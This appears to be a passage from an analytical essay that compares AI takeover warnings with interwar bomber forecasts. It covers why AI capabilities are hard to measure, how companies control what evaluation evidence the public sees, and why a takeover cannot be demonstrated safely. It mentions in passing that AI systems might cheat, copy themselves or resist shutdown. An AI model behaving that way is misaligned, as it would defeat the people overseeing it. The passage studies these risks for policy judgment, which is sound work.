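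A weapon usually has a stated purpose, but AI capabilities are general, and companies often discover them after training. This makes claims about them harder to state exactly and leaves less to calculate in advance. Watson-Watt could put the length of a bomber's wing into a formula, but nobody can work out from a model's design whether it will be good at virology or at breaking encryption. Kinniment and colleagues add that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure even in finished models.

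Because AI systems are general, progress in one ability can also be evidence of progress in others. Christiano says he changed his view partly because AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month. A system that suddenly improves at mathematics may have improved at programming and planning too, whereas a better bombsight would not have been evidence about poison gas. But the system may have improved only where a computer can check the answer, so people judging a warning still have to test the ability it concerns.

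Governments controlled most of the important weapons research before 1939, while companies lead in AI. This makes warnings easier to judge in one way, because companies sell their models and outsiders can test them. Anthropic also let METR see private data, which no air ministry would have shown to a charity. But the companies still decide what the public learns. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about AI research, saying the evidence could help other developers. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol. It is especially hard to weigh motives and look for what is unsaid when the company with the best evidence is also selling the product. Lawmakers who want to check METR's conclusion about Anthropic will find much of the evidence missing, a problem that Tizard's committee didn't have after Daventry.

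The greatest difficulty in judging the warning is that nobody can safely stage a full demonstration of an AI takeover, because a successful one would be a real takeover. By contrast, American scientists exploded an atomic bomb in the New Mexico desert three weeks before Hiroshima, and anyone present could see that it worked. Controlled tests of AI can cover only separate parts of a takeover, such as whether a system can do research, cheat, copy itself or resist being shut down. A system might pass every test yet be unable to combine these abilities, or it might combine them in a way that no examiner had thought of. The last step also becomes harder, because a government that waits for proof may find that it can no longer act on it.

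### Believing in the bomber

Fisher and Severini, of Georgetown University's government department, raise an objection that no test of a model could answer. They argue that people who expect human-level AI soon are relying on beliefs about history as much as on technical knowledge, and that those beliefs can be self-fulfilling. If companies and governments think such AI is inevitable, each will race to build it first. They write that if it does become inevitable, this will largely be because "enough powerful competitors" believed it was.

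They don't discuss the interwar bomber, but it is a good test of their argument because so many people thought nothing could stop it. Some of the history fits their argument. The British government took Baldwin's line to mean that Britain needed as many aircraft as its rivals, and every country that built bombers gave its neighbours a reason to build more. Governments did have alternatives. In March 1933 Britain proposed to the disarmament conference in Geneva that countries give up bombing from the air, except for policing remote regions. Germany walked out that October and the conference achieved nothing. Believing that bombers were coming anyway may have made governments less willing to compromise, but Hitler's plans were a more obvious obstacle.

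Other events fit the argument badly. Germany, whose bombers the British feared most, cancelled its two four-engined long-range bombers in 1937 and concentrated on smaller aircraft. People who thought a danger was certain could also still change what they built. In December 1937 Sir Thomas Inskip persuaded the British cabinet to put fighters ahead of bombers, and fear of the bomber had already helped to pay for radar.

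Believing a forecast also didn't change what the machines could do. Governments that expected a knock-out blow built fleets of bombers, but bombing didn't make London surrender. Japan's spending on Ku-Go never produced a ray that could stop a bomber. In terms of the five parts, a forecast can help someone acquire a machine and bring the date forward, but it can't make the machine possible or produce the predicted effect.

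A government could own a thousand bombers and leave them on the ground. That is less reassuring for AI takeover than it was for the bomber, because if Christiano is right about how training works, a company that builds superintelligence in order to be first may not be able to decide how it is used.

His own forecast doesn't treat the technology as inevitable. He gives his odds for a world in which nobody slows down, and he asks developers to slow down. People who repeat the odds should state that condition.
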